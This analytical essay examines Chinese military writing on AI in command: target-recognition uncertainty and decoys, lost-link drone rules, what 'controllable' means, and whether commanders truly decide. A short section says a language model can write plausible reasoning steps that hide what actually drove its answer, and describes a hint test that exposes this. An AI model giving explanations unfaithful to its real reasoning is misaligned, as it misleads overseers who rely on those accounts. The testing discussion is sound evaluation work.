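A later *PLA Daily* article, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, which People's Daily Online carried on 5 November 2026, identifies a problem that explaining one algorithm will not solve. It argues that technology has embedded uncertainty, in a less visible form, in every link of the intelligentized command chain rather than removing it. The article also acknowledges that commanders can now see more, calculate faster and act more precisely, which has made the battlefield far more "transparent".

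The decoy shows how this could happen in the arrangement Zeng and Zheng recommend. The small model on the drone gives the vehicle a score of 94 per cent, but the drone sends only the word "launcher" to save bandwidth. The large model in the rear treats that word as a fact and recommends a strike, and a red symbol appears on the commander's map. If the commander asks for an explanation, the large model can give a sensible account that begins with a launcher at the edge of the wood. That account cannot include the small model's uncertainty, because the drone never sent the score. To be useful, a trace of the reasoning would have to go back through both models to the original picture.

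Even if the drone sent its score, the number could mislead. Suppose the enemy has placed four real launchers and 16 decoys in a valley, and the program labels 95 per cent of real launchers and 60 per cent of decoys as launchers. On average it will report 3.8 real launchers and 9.6 decoys. The chance that a reported launcher is real is therefore:

3.8 / (3.8 + 9.6) ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent

The screen might still show 94 per cent beside every one of them, because the score is based on training pictures that contained few decoys. Neither a heat map nor a readable model would show how many decoys the enemy had built, so that information has to come from intelligence officers.

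Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) had raised a related problem in *PLA Daily* a few months earlier. In *辩证看待精确指挥*, they argue that a flood of information, a fast-changing situation and a determined enemy can create new kinds of fog, so precision in command is always relative to the technology and information available. They want commanders to use technology to get more accurate detail without waiting for a complete and clear picture, and say commanders must practise making decisions under uncertainty.

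Zhu and Cai do not discuss explainability, but their advice limits how much explanation a commander can use. They warn against getting trapped in local details and stifling subordinates' initiative. A commander who opens the heat map for every vehicle is doing the operator's job and slowing everyone down. But one who sees only red symbols cannot tell which parts of the plan are doubtful. A sensible compromise would be to show commanders the few uncertain judgements that could change the plan and leave the rest for their staff to inspect.

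Specialists outside the PLA describe the same difficulty. In a July 2026 report by Taiwan's United Daily News, Chou Yu-ping (周宇平), a former planning chief at the Taiwanese air force's air defence command, says that an AI system's judgement about a target is always a probability, not a plain yes or no. He warns that during a mass attack commanders may have very little time to act on the probabilities on their screens, and that the moral burden will fall on whoever presses the button. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* proposes a method for measuring how much decisions improve when AI-aided target recognition shows its uncertainty. According to the paper, military decision-support systems lack an effective way to display that uncertainty. The valley example suggests that the display must also account for the chance that the enemy is deceiving the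 sensor.

### Explanations that sound right

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the causes of a model's output, and plausible if a person finds it reasonable. A heat map that highlights a vehicle's launch tube is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model was responding to the churned mud around the vehicle. An operator who trusts that map will look for the wrong kind of mistake.

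Wood takes his main example from a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which shows a picture of a dog with two heat maps. One marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring, but the map for the absurd answer looks almost the same. The example covers one picture and one kind of explanation, so it proves that an explanation can mislead in this way but not how often this happens.

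Testers can look for the same failure in a military program. If a heat map marks the tube as the most important area, they can cover the tube and run the program again. If the score falls only from 94 to 90 per cent, but covering the mud lowers it to 35, the map was probably wrong about what the model used. A grey rectangle may also lower the score just because it makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so testers would need to cover other areas of the same size for comparison.

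Displayed reasoning needs a different check because a language model can write plausible steps that have little to do with how it reached its answer. A tester could add a misleading hint to the input, such as a note that a senior officer believes the vehicle is a launcher. If the answer changes and the written steps never mention the note, they have left out the real cause, and an officer who reads only the steps cannot discover this.

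A recent American case shows how persuasive a wrong output can become. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* recounts a CNN investigation of an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A US special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

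The case shows that a report can look properly reasoned while resting on a false claim. It is not direct evidence of unfaithful explanations, because nobody has shown that the chatbot's stated reasons differed from its real ones. Thorne also describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues found that non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. Officers reading an algorithm's account of its own reasoning may be in a similar position, because they know much more about launchers than about how the model works.

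For this reason, "checkable" is probably the most valuable word in Zeng and Zheng's sentence. An officer who can open the original picture and the radar recording does not have to rely on the software's description of them. In the decoy case, a second look from another angle would help more than a better explanation from the software.

### Whether military AI needs explanations at all

Wood doubts that explanations help the people who use weapons. He argues that most simple autonomous weapons do not need them, and that many military programs with basic AI are already transparent. Opacity may also be harmless where a system is unlikely to pick the wrong target. His example is the AI pilots that the US research agency DARPA developed for dogfights between jets. They are almost certainly opaque in some respects, but they have few opportunities to attack the wrong thing. The decoy is a harder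 case because the enemy built it to cause a targeting mistake.

Wood says explanations have no value during a mission when a weapon operates without supervision, because nobody is there to read them. An explanation in advance would not help much either, because it would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might meet a target, and would be either too long to use or incomplete. A May 2020 article in PLA Daily warned that human supervision might weaken or disappear as AI spread from tactics to strategy. If that happened, explainability as Zeng and Zheng describe it would help engineers before and after a battle but would not restrain a weapon during one.

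When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood argues, a short explanation may omit the factor that causes a mistake, while a full one takes too long to read and may require training in computer science. He also fears that good explanations will encourage armies to cut back on training. Commanders might assume that anyone with general experience of AI could take over an unfamiliar system, or treat an explanation as proof that the system is safe to use.

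Wood thinks that users mainly need to predict how a system will behave, and he compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but its handler knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than the handler does but predict this one less well. Wood can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. He could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food about, but the stranger would ask "faster than what?" because they don't know how fast Buddy usually sniffs.

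This argument is persuasive in the case of the decoy. An operator who has worked with the program for a year may know that it labels almost any warm tube as a launcher, and so will look for wheel tracks without needing a heat map. The 2020 *PLA Daily* article was close to Wood's view, because it raised concerns about predictability as well as robustness. Zeng and Zheng leave predictability out, even though it may be more useful to an operator than an explanation.

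Wood's comparison works less well for the system that Zeng and Zheng want. A handler learns a dog's habits over years, but rapid updates could change the program's behavior overnight. What the operator knows about warm tubes might then be out of date, and a short notice of what the update changed would be more useful than long experience. The PLA also has little combat experience from which its operators could learn how a program reacts to a real enemy's tricks. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, test their systems thoroughly and set them to avoid false alarms even if that means missing some real targets. The argument depends heavily on those assumptions, since a handler's skill cannot make up for a badly tested program.

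Wood disagrees with Zeng and Zheng less than his title might suggest. He accepts that explanations help designers find faults and help engineers repair a system after it does something unexpected, and Zeng and Zheng make their own demand in a passage on development. Their positions conflict only if the PLA takes "traceable and checkable" to mean that an officer can read an explanation during a battle and know whether to fire. In that situation, a second sensor and a good knowledge of the program's usual mistakes would help the officer more than an explanation.

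## Controllability and the power to stop a weapon

A second sensor may show that a missile launcher is a decoy, but this doesn't help if the weapon is already in the air and nobody can call it back. In Chinese texts, "controllable" (可控) can mean that people are able to stop a weapon. It can also refer to two other qualities, and a weapon with either one may still be impossible to stop.

### Three senses of one word

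The word does not say who does the controlling. That could be:

- a planner, who sets limits before the mission for the system to stay within;
- an officer, who can interrupt or end what the system is doing;
- a country, which can make and improve the technology without foreign suppliers.

PLA Daily (2023) describes the first kind of control in an article of 20 April on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles that fight beside crewed ones. The mission gives each uncrewed platform a starting state, a final state and constraints on what happens in between. Within these limits, the platform keeps formation, avoids threats and carries out the crew's orders with some independence. The article treats complete dependence on the crew as a weakness in a complex, fast-changing fight. The final state is the planned end of the mission, so the platform could respect every constraint and still have no way to respond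 if an officer changes his mind.

The second sense is closest to what Wu Qian, a Defence Ministry spokesman, said on 30 November 2023, when a reporter asked about news stories that China and the United States might agree to limit unsupervised military AI. Wu said China wanted to agree with other countries on rules that would prevent misuse and keep the relevant weapon systems "always under human control" (永远处于人类控制之下). "Always" suggests that somebody can still step in after launch, although Wu did not spell this out. China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons is more explicit, saying people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Both texts describe what China wants from an international agreement, which is weaker evidence than a PLA regulation would be.

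The best illustration of the third sense, "independent and controllable" (自主可控), comes from outside the PLA. In UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, a Taiwanese report from May 2026, the defence researcher Chieh Chung (揭仲) explains that the PLA needs advanced chips because large drone swarms and automatic target recognition take a lot of computing power to train. The US ban on selling high-performance processors to China cuts the PLA off from its cheapest and most convenient source. Chieh expects this to slow improvements to the algorithms in autonomous weapons, a problem that a good Chinese chip would solve.

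A single document can move between senses of control without marking the change. China's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* is a paper on military AI for the United Nations, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in English in April 2025. It begins with the familiar civilian formula that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", and later calls for people to control the relevant weapon systems (由人控制). Only the second phrase requires people to do the controlling, though readers may naturally take it as an explanation of the first. Neither phrase specifies whether people must control the weapon throughout a mission or only beforehand.

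A manufacturer could also exploit the ambiguity of "controllable". It could truthfully call a drone controllable because the drone will not leave its programmed area, because an operator can recall it, or because every chip in it is Chinese. A buyer who wanted one of these qualities might get another. Authors who use the word don't necessarily intend to deceive, since a broad term also helps engineers, diplomats and industrial planners agree on wording.

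### The Defence Ministry's statement of March 2026

The ministry returned to the subject on 11 March 2026, when its spokesman Jiang Bin answered a reporter who said that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The first claim almost certainly refers to a dispute with the American AI company Anthropic. According to *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government then told the relevant agencies to phase out its products.

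Jiang Bin warned against letting AI influence war decisions "excessively" and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said this could lead to technology running out of control (失控), as in the film *The Terminator*. The official English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Turkish broadcaster TRT World repeated that sentence.

The sentence does not appear in the Chinese version, where the Defence Ministry says only that people should take the leading role in military uses of AI (由人主导). This is a weaker demand, because a general can lead an operation without being able to stop every weapon in it. The ministry had probably not changed its position, since Wu's 2023 statement and the 2025 UN paper both have the stronger wording in Chinese. But anyone who quotes the March statement as a Chinese commitment to human control of weapons is relying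 on the translation.

Neither version defines which weapon systems are "relevant" or what an officer must be able to do to them. Jiang Bin was criticising a rival and did not describe any PLA practice. China is not asking armies to give up AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

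### Two proposals published by Brookings

In September 2026 two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue tried to be more specific about control. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American view by Melanie Sisson of Brookings with a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who spells his surname Jang in his article on Anthropic. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what each of them wants.

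Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's influence. The country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an order, and could have only minutes to decide.

Jiang proposes red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. PLA Daily's May 2020 article imagined AI picking out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as a war began, and warned that shorter decision times would make each side more inclined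 to strike first.

Sisson's rule and Jiang's red lines restrict who or what may start an attack. Such a restriction is easier to state than a duty to keep control of the attack afterwards. A hotline helps once something has gone wrong, but only by letting one government tell the other that it didn't order the attack, not by stopping the software.

Jiang's remaining proposal is that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. A year earlier, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) had noted that the dialogue still had no agreed glossary. The Chinese team had begun to define meaningful human control, but the American team's terminology did not include it.

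A 2023 report from Tsinghua CISS describes almost a decade of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, in which states disagreed over how people should control the use of force and how much control was necessary. The report traces the dispute partly to different ideas of what control involves in technology, operations and decision-making.

The nuclear proposal has the best prospects because it extends a principle the two governments have already accepted. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Agreement on conventional weapons is harder to reach, because both armies want drones that can keep fighting when the enemy interferes with their communications.

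### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose the PLA launches an armed drone at noon to destroy air-defence radars. It flies at 120 kilometres an hour. At 12:10 an officer approves an attack on a radar beside a village, and the drone will reach the radar at 12:30. The radio link fails at 12:20. At 12:25 headquarters learns that refugees are sheltering next to the radar.

This kind of failure would be normal in a war. PLA Daily (2021) lists jamming, reconnaissance and strikes among the threats that uncrewed forces pose, so the enemy's drones might cut the link.

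Until 12:20 the officer was "on the loop", supervising the drone and able to step in. He is now "out of the loop" and can no longer interrupt the attack. A relay aircraft or a satellite channel might restore contact, but the enemy may be jamming those too.

The limits that planners set beforehand still apply because the drone's own software stores them, but some are more dependable than others. A boundary on the map works only if the drone can determine its position, and jamming may also block satellite navigation. If the drone then estimates its position from its own movement and the error grows by 100 metres a minute, it could be a kilometre off by 12:30. Planners would have to leave a margin at least that wide inside the boundary. A limit on the type of target depends on recognition software, which a decoy can fool.

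Even perfect limits would not protect the refugees. The radar is inside the permitted area, is the right kind of target, and has been approved by an officer, so the drone can attack it without breaking any rule and remain fully controllable in the first sense.

The jamming does not affect the drone's independence from foreign suppliers. That independence makes it less likely that a foreign supplier has left a hidden way to disable the drone or take it over, but it does not help the officer control the drone.

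What happens at 12:30 depends on the action that somebody chose in advance for a lost link:

| Action after losing the link | Result at the radar | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the whole mission | The drone attacks and then looks for other radars | Nobody can respond to new information |
| Attack approved targets only | The drone attacks this radar but no others | An approval may be out of date |
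| Circle and wait | No attack unless the link returns | The drone burns fuel and is easier to shoot down |
| Return to base | No attack | The enemy can protect a radar by jamming |
| Crash on open ground | No attack | The PLA loses the drone, which must also judge where it is safe to fall |

Circling, returning and crashing all protect the refugees, but no officer stops the drone at 12:25 in any of these cases. A planner who knew nothing about the refugees decided that the drone should not attack if it received no communication. This form of control uses limits set beforehand to make up for the loss of the power to interrupt.

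The planner must also decide how long the link can be silent before it counts as lost. With a limit of one minute, the drone travels only 2 kilometres before it reacts, but the enemy can send it home with a minute of jamming. With a limit of 15 minutes, brief interference does not send it home, but the drone in this example would reach the radar and attack five minutes before the limit expired.

Planners need to settle several other matters before launch. Approvals could lapse after a few minutes unless an officer renews them. The drone needs a rule for when its position is too uncertain for it to attack. The platforms in the 2023 article avoid threats automatically, so planners must say whether a drone may leave its permitted area to escape a missile. The drone also needs a way to check that a recall order is genuine, because an enemy who could forge one could send a swarm home.

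The safer the drone's response to losing contact, the more an enemy gains by jamming it, so a commander in a hard fight will be tempted to choose "continue the whole mission". That choice breaks Wu's rule of "always under human control" if the rule means that somebody can intervene at every moment, but it is acceptable if the rule means only that people set the limits. Chinese and American officers could both promise human control but program their drones in opposite ways, which Jiang's shared definition is supposed to prevent.

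An army could reasonably choose differently for different missions. A drone hunting warships far out at sea is much less likely to meet refugees than one flying over villages, so the case for letting it continue is stronger.

### Military rules before algorithms

Somebody must have the authority to make these choices. The October 2026 *PLA Daily* article "Military rules before algorithms" puts that authority ahead of the technology in its title. 军规 (*jungui*) means the rules that bind an army, so the title concerns the institution rather than its programmers. The article argues that technology alone does not change war, which is a practical reason to put the rules first.

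That argument is about fighting effectively. It supports clear rules but not any particular restraint, since a rule that every drone must continue when its link fails would be as clear as a rule that it must return. The title is therefore weak evidence that *PLA Daily* wants officers to be able to stop a weapon.

The order does matter for the drone. Suppose its software brings it home after a minute without a signal, and enemy jamming ruins three missions in a morning. A frustrated battalion officer may want to change the setting to "continue". If a regulation reserves that change for a higher headquarters, the limit will probably stay in place. Without such a regulation, the officer can change the setting at will, so it is only a default and the planner who chose it has very little control.

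### The AI commander in a laboratory

Researchers can also control a system by keeping it away from anything it could harm. Stephen Chen's 2024 article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes how a team led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing built a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. They gave it supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but no AI may hold that command over real forces. Only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA, under the principle that the Party commands the gun.

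The team kept the program inside the laboratory. This is an extreme version of limits set beforehand, and its main advantage is that it does not rely on the program's judgement. If the virtual commander orders a disastrous attack, nobody gets hurt, because its orders move only simulated troops. For the same reason, the arrangement provides little evidence about the power to interrupt. Ending a war game does not show that a general could withdraw an AI's order after real units had begun to carry it out.

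Containment also stops working once a system is used outside its confined setting. Chieh told UDN that in early 2026 the PLA tested a different command tool, based on language models, in battalion-level units. Such a tool has no authority to give orders, but its advice can affect real troops if an officer accepts it.

Chen describes an arrangement in which humans keep command at headquarters while drones and robotic dogs at the front get more freedom to move and fire. This protects the Party's authority over the army, and it fits a December 2026 *PLA Daily* article that lists bearing final responsibility as one of the things humans contribute to war. But it gives the most freedom to the machines that are most likely to lose their radio links, so human control over them may consist entirely of decisions made before launch.

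## The commander's final decision and responsibility

When planners decide before launch how a drone will act without its radio link, somebody may later have to answer for what it does. Writers in *PLA Daily* consistently hold that computers may sort reports, draft plans and shorten the time between seeing a target and striking it, but that a human commander makes the final decision and bears the responsibility. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, traced this claim through eight and a half years of the newspaper.

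### The argument

One author whom Lim paraphrases wrote in 2025 that AI cannot settle who holds authority and responsibility in command, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Using force requires somebody who bears the risk and answers for the result.
2. Only a human commander can do that.
3. A human commander must therefore take the final decision.

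The second step is the hardest to dispute. A court can imprison an officer, the Party can expel him, and he may lose his life or the soldiers under him. A program has none of this at stake, however good it becomes. Engineers can delete it, but that would not punish it or give the victims' families anyone to hold to account.

*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How can competence in command meet the challenge of algorithms?"), a *PLA Daily* article of 3 December 2026, combines the claim that people bear responsibility with the weaker claim that people and algorithms have different strengths. It says algorithms are good at fast calculation, recognising patterns and handling masses of information, while people understand complex situations, see into the nature of war, make value judgements and bear "ultimate responsibility" (承担终极责任).

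The author presents all of these human contributions as the core of human wisdom (人类智慧). But understanding a situation is a skill, and a program may one day do it better than a tired officer. An army assigns responsibility, and can do so regardless of a person's skill. Better software would therefore weaken the argument for human commanders that rests on understanding, but not the one that rests on responsibility.

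The Chinese word for responsibility, 责任 (*zeren*), covers both a duty held beforehand and blame received afterwards. "The commander bears responsibility" could therefore mean that the commander has a duty to act before a strike, such as checking each target, or only that the commander takes the blame afterwards, perhaps without having done anything.

*The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) makes a more political case for human primacy. It appeared in *People's Navy*, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, and the US Naval War College published a translation. Zhang Long warns against both despising AI and thinking it can do everything. He writes that AI can change the form of war, but that war remains bloody politics, and officers, soldiers and the common people still determine how it ends.

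Zhang Long also expects weapon systems with a weak centre or no centre, which he says will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". A sailor could reasonably conclude that people decide wars but machines increasingly decide what happens in them. Another article in the series went further. It praised unmanned systems for gaining flexibility by removing the need for command and control, according to Christopher Sharman, director of the institute that published the translations.

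### What Lim counted

Lim began with more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it contained wording such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" or "human-in-the-loop".

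| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Give a human commander the final decision or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

The 2025 figure is about three articles a week, which is a lot of repetition for a newspaper that prints nothing without authorization. The growth is less impressive because, according to Lim, articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years. Most of the increase therefore probably came from the newspaper writing more about that subject. The figures do support Lim's main point that growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the claim.

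A keyword search does not identify whose position an article states or which military it discusses. PLA authors often write about foreign armies, so the search might count an article describing the Pentagon's "human-in-the-loop" policy as a Chinese assertion. It would also miss articles that made the point in unusual words. Lim did not classify the articles by hand and gives no error rate. He asks readers to treat the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way.

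The category also combines the argument's premise and conclusion, since an article qualified if it gave the human either the final decision or the responsibility for it. The 153 articles counted for 2025 may therefore include many or very few that reason from one to the other.

Lim treats the repetition as evidence of a commitment that the institution has made publicly and declined to revise, whether or not it is sincere. He does not claim to know what officers privately believe. A count of phrases also cannot show how long an officer has to decide, or what the software does if he fails to answer.

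Lim also compared the kinds of reasons authors gave. Language about commanders and battlefields outnumbered language about Party control by well over 20 to one, so Zhang Long's political argument is unusual for *PLA Daily*. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio. In the PLA, an author who defends the commander's professional role may also be protecting the officer corps from political interference.

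### Answering for a decision without taking it

The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while he sleeps and a junior officer has the watch. Similarly, a commander could switch on an air-defence system, let it choose which incoming missiles to shoot down, and accept the blame if it hit an airliner. A human would bear the risk and answer for the result, but would not have made the final decision to fire.

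The argument holds only if whoever answers for an action must also have decided on it. *PLA Daily* authors do not hold to this strictly. Lim found that when they discuss autonomy, they describe commanders who give machines limited freedom to act but keep the authority to intervene.

A defender of the argument could reply that blame is fair only if a person had some real influence over what happened. The captain had that influence because he knew how well the junior officer was trained and had left orders to wake him if another ship came close. This version of the argument allows delegation, but the commander's formal approval is not enough unless he knows what the system is likely to do and has the time and power to refuse.

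Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian army, states similar conditions more plainly in The New Indian Express' *AI cannot provide a moral buffer in war decisions*. He says commanders must have enough awareness of the situation, enough time, and the ability to override or abort. He also wants the law to specify which decisions people may hand to AI. The Chinese passages that Lim quotes set neither a minimum time nor a standard for what a commander must know.

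Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a subordinate, because no one below the commander shares the blame if a program misapplies its limits. When the junior officer ignores the captain's orders, an inquiry can punish both of them. An inquiry into a program's error might turn to the engineer who changed the code the night before or the tester who passed it, but the slogan about the commander covers neither. The slogan makes it easy to assign responsibility, perhaps too easy, because the officer at the end of the chain may have had less influence over the mistake than anyone else involved.

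### Eight proposals a minute

Even when a commander makes every decision, his approval can be nominal. Suppose software at a headquarters proposes eight strikes a minute and one commander must approve each one. If he does nothing else, he has 7.5 seconds per proposal. That is long enough to read the target type and map reference, but not to open the drone picture, question a scout or find out whether the villagers have left.

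If a proper check takes 45 seconds, eight proposals a minute create six minutes of work every minute. After ten minutes the commander will have checked 13 proposals and have 67 waiting. Clearing that queue would take another 50 minutes even if no more arrived, and by then most of the targets would have moved.

Headquarters has several ways out, and each one changes what "the commander decides" means:

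- The commander clicks "approve" on everything. He has made 80 decisions in ten minutes and considered none of them.
- Six officers share the work. Each proposal gets a proper check, but a captain or a major now takes the final decision and the commander supervises.
- The commander approves a class of target, such as artillery in one valley for the next hour. He can think about that carefully, but the software picks the individual guns.
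- The software sorts the proposals by difficulty. If the commander spends two seconds on each of seven clear cases, he has 46 seconds for the doubtful one.
- Headquarters slows the software down to what one person can check. The enemy's guns get more time to fire and move.

Sorting lets the software choose which cases a person examines, although it still looks like the best compromise. A mistake the program makes with high confidence, such as taking a good decoy for a launcher, will go into the two-second pile. The sorting rule therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the strikes. A *PLA Daily* author could describe any of these arrangements as human command, and Lim's keyword count would not distinguish between them.

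Shinghal writes that if an officer rejects the machine's advice, superiors may later ask why he missed an opportunity, but if he accepts it and people die by mistake, he has no "moral buffer". In Shinghal's example, a sensor detects movement in an area where only enemy troops should be, and the system recommends a strike because it lacks the information that civilians are evacuating. The commander has to stop and ask what information the system is missing. An army that records every refusal and praises every fast approval will discourage commanders from asking, even if its regulations require a human decision.

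Press accounts of NUDT's "digital chief of staff" show how easily a description can omit the human decision. In the simulated landing, the program detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move and flagged that the enemy's reserves had not been located, a possible sign of an ambush. According to La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026), the program then automatically assigned reconnaissance units to find them within seconds. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which relays the South China Morning Post, describes the program as recommending that units be sent, which leaves room for an officer to refuse.

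The difference may not matter much for a reconnaissance patrol, since a wasted trip is usually a small loss, but for a missile strike it determines whether the system advises the commander or replaces him. Whether officers with time to refuse would do so depends on how much they trust the system.

### The case for speed

A headquarters could avoid the problem by asking for fewer proposals, but some PLA writers see slowness as the greater danger. The author of an article in PLA Daily (2021) gave a series of figures for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting:

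| War | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost immediate, with drones that both find and strike |

The author concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience already look "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The figures do not quite prove this, because they cover the whole cycle, including the time that sensors and messages take, and faster equipment could account for most of the saving. But they do show why pressure on the commander grows. A commander who takes one minute of a ten-minute cycle accounts for a tenth of it. If machines cut everything else to 30 seconds, that minute becomes two-thirds of the cycle and the obvious thing to cut.

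In August 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, recommended automating at least some of that work. He wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans, and use AI to automate decision-making in real time. His article in *China Military Science* is one of two covered in a Bloomberg report, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA relays in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*.

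The other article, by scholars from Zhu's university and NUDT, makes a milder proposal. People and machines would make decisions together, with algorithms and big data helping commanders to process information and draw up plans. This is consistent with what *PLA Daily* has published.

Zhu's proposal is harder to reconcile with the newspaper's claim, although much depends on which decisions he means. A radio that changes frequency when it detects jamming and a missile battery that picks its own targets both make decisions in real time, but no commander would want to approve each frequency change. The Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's paraphrase does not make clear which kind of decision Zhu meant. His view may still influence how future officers learn to use such systems, because he runs a college that specialises in communications and the command of ground forces.

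Zhu's enthusiasm matches much of the earlier writing. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by PLA officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. According to the study, "some Chinese scholars" believe that armies everywhere will find military AI "necessary" despite concerns about safety and reliability. Most of the articles urged China to act quickly. Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, whose work the study also discusses, warned that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so in a war.

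Only a few authors urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo wrote in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and a lively imagination could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Caution was rare partly because the researchers chose articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which favours people who write about AI because they believe in it. Bresnick, who picked articles that discussed obstacles, found plenty of doubt. The two findings are compatible, since an author can distrust today's algorithms and still think China has to build them.

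The May 2020 article in PLA Daily called this situation a prisoner's dilemma (囚徒困境). Two armies may both prefer to have officers check every strike, but if only one drops the check, it fires first. Each therefore has a reason to drop it whatever the other does, and both end up with more accidents and less time to prevent a war than either wanted.

The argument from responsibility does not solve this, because it explains why a human should decide but not why an army should accept defeat to keep it that way. An officer who wanted to keep the principle could sort decisions by how much harm a delay or a mistake would do. Shooting down an incoming missile cannot wait, and a mistake will usually just waste an interceptor. Striking a headquarters on another country's mainland can usually wait a few minutes, and a mistake could widen the war. Sorting decisions this way would allow both Zhu's automation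 and the commander's final decision, but somebody would have to write down which decisions to automate and which to leave to the commander.

### The commanders who are left

Lim objects that the PLA is losing the people its promise depends on. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal reduced the seven-member commission to Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

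The purge continued after Lim wrote. The Politburo expelled both men from the Party and the military in September, and The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that key posts were still empty. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo in November.

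Bresnick and two colleagues suggested in March 2026 that China's leaders might use AI to make up for an officer corps they considered weak and inexperienced. Lim found almost no support for this idea in *PLA Daily*, whose contributors say AI's role is to assist commanders. Lim argues that if Xi is replacing experienced judgement with software, he is contradicting the military's stated position. Lim cannot show that Xi intends this, and says the reasons for the January removals remain uncertain.

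One reply to the objection is that Xi has been refilling some posts. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior roles. Joel Wuthnow, one of the analysts Lim discusses, considers the disruption temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials may have less standing to contradict Xi.

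Before the January announcement, China Leadership Monitor had noted that Xi rarely dismissed operational commanders, possibly because he needed their expertise. That observation is less reassuring after the fall of Zhang Youxia and Liu. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* finds that the regional theatre commands, which would run a war, lost more senior officers than any other part of the PLA except the service branches. The theatre commands and service branches both have many senior posts, so the totals do not prove that Xi singled out commanders.

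A more basic reply is that accountability does not depend on experience. A court can punish a new general as easily as an experienced one, so the purges do not weaken the second step of the argument. They do weaken the other half of the December article, its claim that people understand complex situations and see into the nature of war, because inexperienced generals may not do this well. The PLA could still say truthfully that a human bears the responsibility, but this would be less reassuring if the commander lacked the experience to make a sound decision.

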